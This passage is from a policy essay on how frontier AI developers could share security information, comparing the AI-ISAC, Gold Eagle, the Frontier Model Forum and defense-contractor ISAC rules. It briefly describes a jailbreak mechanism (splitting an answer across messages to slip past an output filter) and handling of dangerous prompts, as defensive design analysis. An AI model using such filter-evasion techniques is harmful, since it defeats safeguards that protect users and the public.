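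Ten days after Bloomberg's report on distillation, Omeed Assefi, the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, discussed AI at a conference. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) quotes him as wanting America to be "a giant in the AI space globally". He also wanted to make sure companies didn't break the law through "information-sharing and collaboration", so his remarks gave the developers little reassurance.

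In June, Meserole asked for clear guidance on what security information companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. On July 8, the Justice Department restarted its business review letters, which let a company ask for the department's view of a proposed arrangement. The FMF's members could use this process, but it is not publicly known whether they have. Morrison Foerster was still describing the old guidance as lost in July, so the agencies had apparently not replaced it.

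FDD also wants Congress to extend CISA 2015's protections explicitly to AI companies.

### The AI-ISAC

The White House proposed an AI-ISAC in its July 2025 AI Action Plan. The Department of Homeland Security would lead the center, where companies could share information about AI-related threats with each other and the government.

Seven months later, officials were still discussing how to set up the center. In Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, Nick Andersen of CISA described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and a "pre-decisional memo" with several options. He knew of no launch timeline. The government still had to decide how to divide leadership between officials and industry, and it didn't want to duplicate what private groups were already doing.

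FDD urged the administration in April to speed up its work. In June, Meserole advised policymakers to strengthen existing channels "rather than creating entirely new" ones, because building on trusted relationships would be faster. He may be right, but the FMF runs one of the existing channels and might become less important if the government opened its own.

The FMF's agreement serves six developers, while an AI-ISAC could also serve companies that use AI. A hospital that discovers an attack on its AI system, for example, can't report it to the FMF's members through their private agreement.

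AI also lacks the official status of critical infrastructure, which industries such as defense and energy have. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) covered a report in August that urged the government to grant AI that status and put CISA in charge of protecting it. Designation would give the industry access to more federal services. If AI followed the pattern of other sectors, it could also get its own coordinating council, and an ISAC could work with that council as ND-ISAC does with the defense council.

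### Gold Eagle

Gold Eagle began with an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and power companies. The Treasury had to consult the national cyber director, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA. Companies take part voluntarily.

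The FMF's members share information about the weaknesses and dangerous abilities of AI models, while the clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, deals with flaws in software generally, which AI systems can now find in large numbers. Without coordination, two developers might scan the same open-source program, find the same flaw and send separate reports to the volunteers who maintain it. Gold Eagle is supposed to prevent this duplication, confirm that flaws are real, decide which need fixing first and help distribute the patches.

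When the White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle in July, it said the group had already begun receiving and prioritizing vulnerabilities, but didn't say how many. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported that developers of open-source models were taking part, but Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, didn't name them. The article mentions Nvidia, Meta and Reflection as American companies that offer such models. If Nvidia or Reflection has joined, Gold Eagle includes a developer that the FMF doesn't.

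Neither the order nor the announcement specifies whether participants learn who found a flaw. The finder may be happy to take credit, but the company whose software contains the flaw may prefer to stay anonymous until it has a patch.

Companies might also worry about the NSA's role. The agency helps with defense but also gathers foreign intelligence, and an unpatched flaw can be useful for spying. The order doesn't specify how agencies may use the vulnerabilities that the clearinghouse receives.

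The same order called for a separate voluntary arrangement in which developers can let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get access. The order does require confidentiality and intellectual property protections for this arrangement.

### The plans since September

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force to coordinate the government's work with AI companies, critical infrastructure and civil society groups. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that CISA had no visible role. A month later, *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported that the agency was still missing from public discussions of the task force. Experts warned that without CISA the task force could have trouble working with infrastructure operators.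 CISA's absence also makes the future of the AI-ISAC harder to predict, because CISA officials had been developing it.

The task force may still affect what developers have to share. EconoTimes, citing Reuters, reported that task force members met on November 12 and discussed national standards for how AI developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. The report described possible approaches but no adopted rule.

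In September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were planning a standards body without government oversight, which they hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies had originally wanted federal oversight, but that a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration.

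The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would be modeled on FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The reports don't describe its enforcement powers. If it can penalize its members, they may be more guarded with it than with the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), where a developer can describe a jailbreak to help its rivals fix the same problem.

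## Which of the contractors' rules would suit AI developers

Most of the contractors' rules could work for AI developers with changes. AI developers can give away more by describing an attack than contractors can, and they have no dominant customer to urge them to join. The judgments below are inferences from the contractors' experience and from two other sharing centers, a private one that US telecommunications carriers formed in 2026 and the one for state and local governments, which began charging its members in 2025.

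| The contractors' rule | What it depends on | Is this true of AI developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Begin with a few firms that trust each other | Common attackers and some existing trust | Mostly |
| Name sources inside the group and nowhere else | A name that helps recipients more than it hurts the source | Yes for attacks on networks, less clearly for flaws in models |
| Fund the body from members | Members that can afford it | Yes for large developers, not for all small ones |
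| Keep policy talks in a separate council | Officials with a clear responsibility for the industry | Not yet |
| Widen membership in circles | A reason for other companies to join | Partly |

### Starting with a few firms

Some of DSIE's founders already discussed break-ins in the NSIE, and all of them faced persistent attackers. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) have similar advantages. They have had a sharing agreement since 2025, and a group that wants to copy one company's model has reason to try the others. How well their security teams know each other isn't public, and in the NSIE familiarity between members mattered more than the written rules.

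The carriers also started small. AT&T's *Eight Leading U.S. Communications Firms Form C2 ISAC to Strengthen Cybersecurity Collaboration* (2026) lists eight founders of the Communications Cybersecurity ISAC (C2 ISAC), including AT&T, Verizon, T-Mobile and Comcast. The founding companies' security chiefs make up the first board of the non-profit, which expected to begin work in June.

They also had a common attacker. The Chinese espionage campaign Salt Typhoon breached at least nine US telecommunications companies, according to Mark Montgomery's testimony at the hearing where Visner spoke. Mark Clancy, T-Mobile's chief security officer, told Cybersecurity Dive that the response to it had "amplified" the need for companies to work together privately.

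Clancy's example of a SIM box, a device that sends spam calls and messages, shows what a few firms can do together. T-Mobile can find the box on its own network, but the server that controls it may be on another carrier's. AI developers have the same problem when one customer opens suspicious accounts with several of them.

A small group leaves out companies that may need its warnings more. Clancy conceded that C2 ISAC won't be "fully effective" until it has more members, and it has no timetable for adding them. The contractors took nine years from DSIE's charter to build a wider organization. That is too slow for AI, where DeepSeek released its R1 model less than two years after its founding in 2023. A group of AI developers should therefore start with a date already set for its first expansion.

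### Naming the source

Contractors name the company behind a report so that recipients can judge the report and call its source. Being named usually does the company little harm, since the address of a hostile server reveals nothing about the company's weapons. AI developers would also lose little by naming sources, because a group of six offers hardly any anonymity.

Describing the attack is the bigger problem. To explain how a jailbreak worked on its chatbot, a developer may have to reveal that one filter checks the user's question and another checks the answer, and that the prompt got past the second filter by spreading the answer over several messages. Rivals could then fix the same weakness, but they would also learn how the developer's safeguards work. A contractor can often leave such details out, but when the flaw is in the product itself, there may be little left to share without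 them.

AI developers also recruit each other's staff, so they would often face the problem of analysts changing firms. The NSIE's personal acknowledgment is worth copying, with a stated period that continues after an analyst changes employers. But these moves also help, because former colleagues know whom to call and whom to trust.

The promise not to repeat information outside the group may matter even more to AI developers than to contractors. On June 12, 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to take down two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Hersman (2026) writes in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* that Anthropic disputed the decision and called the trigger a narrow jailbreak. The company restored access on June 30 after reaching an agreement with the government. After that, a developer could reasonably fear losing a product if it described a jailbreak to its peers and one of them told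 an official.

Customers could object that this silence leaves them using a model with a flaw that rival developers know about. The group could answer by giving the developer a deadline to fix the flaw, then publishing a warning that doesn't explain how to exploit it. But if the warning doesn't name the developer, customers won't know whether it concerns the model they use. For a serious flaw that stays unfixed, the public's interest in knowing the developer's name seems stronger than the developer's interest in hiding it, so the rule should allow an exception.

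### Warnings that are dangerous to share

If a file's hash leaks, the attacker may change the file, but anyone who reads a leaked prompt that produces nerve agent instructions can use it. The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients, so ND-ISAC's practice of letting AMBER material circulate among all members would be too loose for such a prompt.

The finder could begin with a general description, such as "requests disguised as translation exercises", and send the exact prompt only to developers whose models fail a test. Each developer would name two or three people allowed to read it, as with a message marked RED. This is slower than posting the prompt on a portal, and a vague description may not be enough to reproduce the problem. The delay is still worth accepting, because nobody can recall a prompt once it has spread, and a developer that receives it a day late can still fix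 its model.

Another difficulty is that some developers release their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep using the old version after the developer fixes the flaw. The developer could still use the warning to improve its next model, but it should probably receive the description first and the prompt only if it needs it.

The rules would have to cover biology as well as computer security. Hersman points out that companies and government already have ways to share information about cyberattacks but no established ones for biological risks. Information about who might misuse a model to make a pathogen is also highly sensitive, so even a developer's own security staff may not be allowed to see it.

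### Paying for it

Members' dues fund ND-ISAC, which spent about $2.2 million in 2024. Six AI developers could cover a budget of that size for about $360,000 each, a small sum for companies of their size. The FMF already charges its members fees, so the core group could easily adopt dues as well.

The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which serves state and local governments, shows the risk of relying on federal money. It was free until the federal government stepped back from funding it, and it introduced fees on June 23, 2025. Its members also gained an interim governance board with a say in its policies. *A Milestone Moment for the MS-ISAC Community* (Kizzee, 2026) calls the board a step toward keeping the center "member-driven". Kizzee, who once ran DSIE, is now a senior vice president responsible for the MS-ISAC's strategy, so he has reason to present the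 change favorably.

The MS-ISAC also shows that fees can reduce membership. It had just over 19,000 members at its peak, when membership was free. Kizzee reports that it passed 5,000 under the new paid model in the first half of 2026, about a quarter of the peak. Some of those who left may never have used the service, so the loss of useful reports was perhaps smaller than the loss of members.

CIS, the non-profit that runs the center, gives a higher figure of nearly 28,000 organizations. This includes every organization eligible under a membership that its state or territory has bought, even if the organization doesn't take part.

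These bulk memberships are still a good idea for AI. A state with fewer than a million people pays $175,000 a year to cover all its eligible public bodies. Similarly, a cloud company could pay for the start-ups that rent its computers. The MS-ISAC also lets organizations with budgets under $25 million ask for a free first year if they can't afford the fee.

Small developers might worry that a body funded by the largest companies would serve those companies first. Discounted dues don't solve this, because a start-up that pays nothing may also have no vote. ND-ISAC gives each voting member one vote in electing directors, however much it pays. An AI center could do the same and reserve a board seat for small developers, although the largest members could still threaten to leave and stop paying dues.

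### Talking to government somewhere else

The contractors' policy council is separate from ND-ISAC, so members could keep exchanging warnings when DHS abolished the legal framework for the council's closed meetings. The separation also keeps government officials out of conversations about recent break-ins.

The carriers have tried sharing information both with and without government officials present. Their older group, the Communications ISAC, dates from 1984 and sits inside CISA. Clancy said that some companies had hesitated to share sensitive data there and had withheld signs of minor activity that proved to be "actually tethered to bigger activity". Companies review what they submit more carefully when officials are present, and he expected to share information that was "a little more raw and early" without them.

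This is the most direct evidence that companies hold back in front of officials, because the same companies had used the government's channel for years. It is also notable because the contractors copied the idea of an exchange from a telecommunications group that met with officials. But Clancy sits on C2 ISAC's board and was speaking at its launch. Although his account explains why the carriers wanted a private channel, it can't show that they share more now.

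An AI sharing group could exclude government officials immediately, but a separate council would need a government agency to talk to. AI has no lead agency and is not officially designated as critical infrastructure. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, predicted to Johnson that any attempt to name a lead agency for AI security would start agencies fighting over the role.

AI developers can form the sharing group before this is settled. Space systems lack the same official status, yet the Space ISAC, founded in 2019, has more than 120 members, according to Visner.

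Hersman's article points to the main drawback of keeping officials at a distance, which is that companies can't see most of what the government knows about who wants to misuse AI because it is classified. She argues for "more bridges" between the two sides. The carriers talk privately and then "distill the useful, important bits" for federal agencies. That works if the companies recognize which bits are important, but they may overlook a harmless-looking login that officials could connect with intelligence. AI developers should therefore have a few employees with security clearances who can take technical details to the government quickly, without bringing officials into every discussion.

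ND-ISAC's executive director also helps run the policy council, which makes sense for an organization with eight employees but isn't worth copying. Large AI developers can afford two directors, and with separate directors, their security staff would have less reason to fear that an account of a break-in might come up in an argument over regulation.

### Adding members in circles

DSIE remained a selective group when the contractors created ND-ISAC around it. DoD then urged every contractor to join the larger organization. It could do so because it is their common customer, and its contracts already require many of them to report incidents and protect data.

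AI developers sell to millions of customers, and no single customer has that influence over all of them. Large developers have some influence over their own suppliers and could make membership a condition of a contract. Cloud companies could encourage the start-ups that use their data centers to join. Neither approach would work on a developer that owns its data centers and doesn't want to join.

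The circles might look like this:

| Circle | Possible members | What they would receive |
|---|---|---|
| Inner | Security teams at the leading developers | Named accounts of attacks, with dangerous prompts limited to those who need them |
| Middle | Smaller developers, cloud companies, chip makers and outside model testers | Technical traces, and warnings about products they make or use |
| Outer | Hospitals, banks and others that use AI models | Indicators they can act on and general advice |

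The inner circle would already include some suppliers, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop models and also rent out computers. Including them could speed up a response, but a start-up might hesitate to describe a weakness to a competitor that also rents it computers.

Companies in the outer circles might complain that they never receive the most useful warnings, as small suppliers could about DSIE. A developer can solve this by releasing the technical traces of an attack, such as a hostile address, to everyone on the first day and sharing its account of the break-in only with the inner circle. Releasing the traces should be the default, because busy analysts will tend to restrict everything if each source is left to decide.

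### When someone tries to steal a model

An attempted theft of model weights would test all of these rules. Someone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's permission and try to remove its safeguards.

Suppose an AI developer notices at night that the account of a technician, who was asleep, has opened files on a server that stores its model weights. An intruder entered through an outside supplier's remote-management software, sent a small test file to an unfamiliar address and stopped. The intruder's tools resemble those of a state-backed group, and the developer finds no sign that the weights left its network.

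The table compares three ways to share the news. Any legal duty to report the incident would apply in all three.

| | ND-ISAC-style rules | Anonymous distribution | A government-run center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other developers learn | Who the target was, the hostile address and how the intruder got in, possibly the same day | The address and the method, after staff have removed identifying details | Whatever officials release, perhaps with classified background for cleared staff |
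| Suppliers learn | Nothing from the group unless they belong to it or the target gives permission | The same edited warning, if they take part | What officials decide to tell them |
| Government learns | Nothing from the group unless the target agrees | The edited warning, if agencies receive it | The target's name and everything it submits |

Under ND-ISAC-style rules, a security engineer at a second developer could call the first and ask which software the intruder had used. She might find the same software on her own servers, and a similar login three weeks earlier. Neither company alone would have known that the group was targeting both. The first developer could still withhold details such as the size of the files, which rivals could use to estimate the size of its model.

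An anonymous warning would also let her search for the hostile address, but her questions would have to go through an intermediary, which could delay the answers by hours while the intruder was still active. Anonymity would protect the target only a little, since few companies have weights that a state would go to such trouble to steal. It would help more in a program with hundreds of participants, where most recipients couldn't guess which one had been attacked.

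Officials could compare the address with classified intelligence and warn companies that no AI group would think to contact, such as a bank using the same remote-management software. They may also be able to act against the attackers. But they depend on the developer to tell them early. The first sign was one odd login, the kind of minor activity that carriers used to withhold from the center inside CISA. A developer that remembers the June takedown might wait until it is sure what happened.

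The supplier of the software needs the warning most urgently, because only it can repair the flaw for everyone. Under ND-ISAC's public rules, a recipient couldn't pass the report on to a supplier outside the group, but the target could still call the supplier directly. The target should do so before it finishes its own investigation.

The best response would combine the channels. On the first day, the target would give its peers a named account of the attack, tell the supplier about the flaw and send the government the technical details. A sharing agreement could require the last two steps, as a condition of membership, when a state group is suspected. This would go further than ND-ISAC's public rules, and some companies might refuse to sign. The requirement seems justified for model weights because their theft could harm people far outside the group, and changing a password afterward wouldn't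 recover them.

The companies would have to file any mandatory report themselves. In slides on incident reporting, the Frontier Model Forum says it is not involved in that process.

### What others have proposed

Most published proposals give the government a larger role than the contractors gave DoD. Cybersecurity Dive reported in February 2026 that the administration's AI-ISAC would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector. Nick Andersen of CISA hoped to design it well enough that companies wouldn't later want "a separate, parallel group". Three months later, the carriers announced such a group alongside the existing center at CISA.

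In *An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security*, Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy propose that Congress fund the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security to receive reports of dangerous abilities in AI models, sort them and pass them on. Defenders would then have time to prepare before the public learned of these abilities. But the bureau also enforces export controls, so developers might be as guarded with it as contractors are with DoD.

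Hersman proposes an AI threat fusion center to bring together what companies and the government know. She is concerned about the next dangerous ability, probably in biology, and thinks arrangements built around cyberattacks will be of little use for it. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) likewise calls the present situation "insufficient" because a handful of companies hold most of the technical expertise. According to Hersman, it recommends more information sharing between government and industry.

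The non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation published the August report that urged critical infrastructure status for AI, with CISA in charge. The report also calls for better information sharing (ARI, 2026). Jessica Maksimov, who wrote it with Terrence Kelly, told Johnson that CISA already has experience with problems that cross several industries. That is a reasonable argument for making CISA the counterpart to a policy council, but the carriers' experience is a reason not to hold the companies' own discussions inside the agency.

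Other proposals concern the law. FDD suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issue a new opinion on sharing information about distillation. Infrastructure associations want Congress to renew CISA 2015, citing AI threats (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). Both changes would help a private group as much as a government one.

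The IT industry's ISAC (IT-ISAC) doubts that AI needs a new center. Its paper *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that phishing and malware don't have their own ISACs. Existing centers already discuss AI threats with their members, and the government could give them its intelligence today. This argument is convincing for attacks that criminals carry out with AI, since a bank that receives a phishing email written by a chatbot can report it to the financial industry's center. It is weaker for jailbreaks and stolen weights, because the people who can fix those problems work at a few AI developers. IT-ISAC also has an interest in opposing a new center, which could compete with it for members.

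The Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group with more than 100 members according to Channel Dive, has proposed something closer to an outer circle. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, August 2026) describes its plan for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). SAFE would collect reports of security incidents involving AI agents, inform the organizations affected, look for patterns and publish recommendations.

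SAFE would also set deadlines, such as 72 hours for telling customers about some incidents. ND-ISAC publishes no such deadline for its members, whose 72-hour rule comes from DoD. AI developers have no customer that can impose a deadline, so they would have to agree on deadlines among themselves. SAFE could reach many companies that the FMF doesn't, but a developer is unlikely to give 100 organizations a working jailbreak or a full account of how someone nearly stole its model. The two groups could complement each other if the FMF's members passed SAFE the parts of their warnings that are safer to share.
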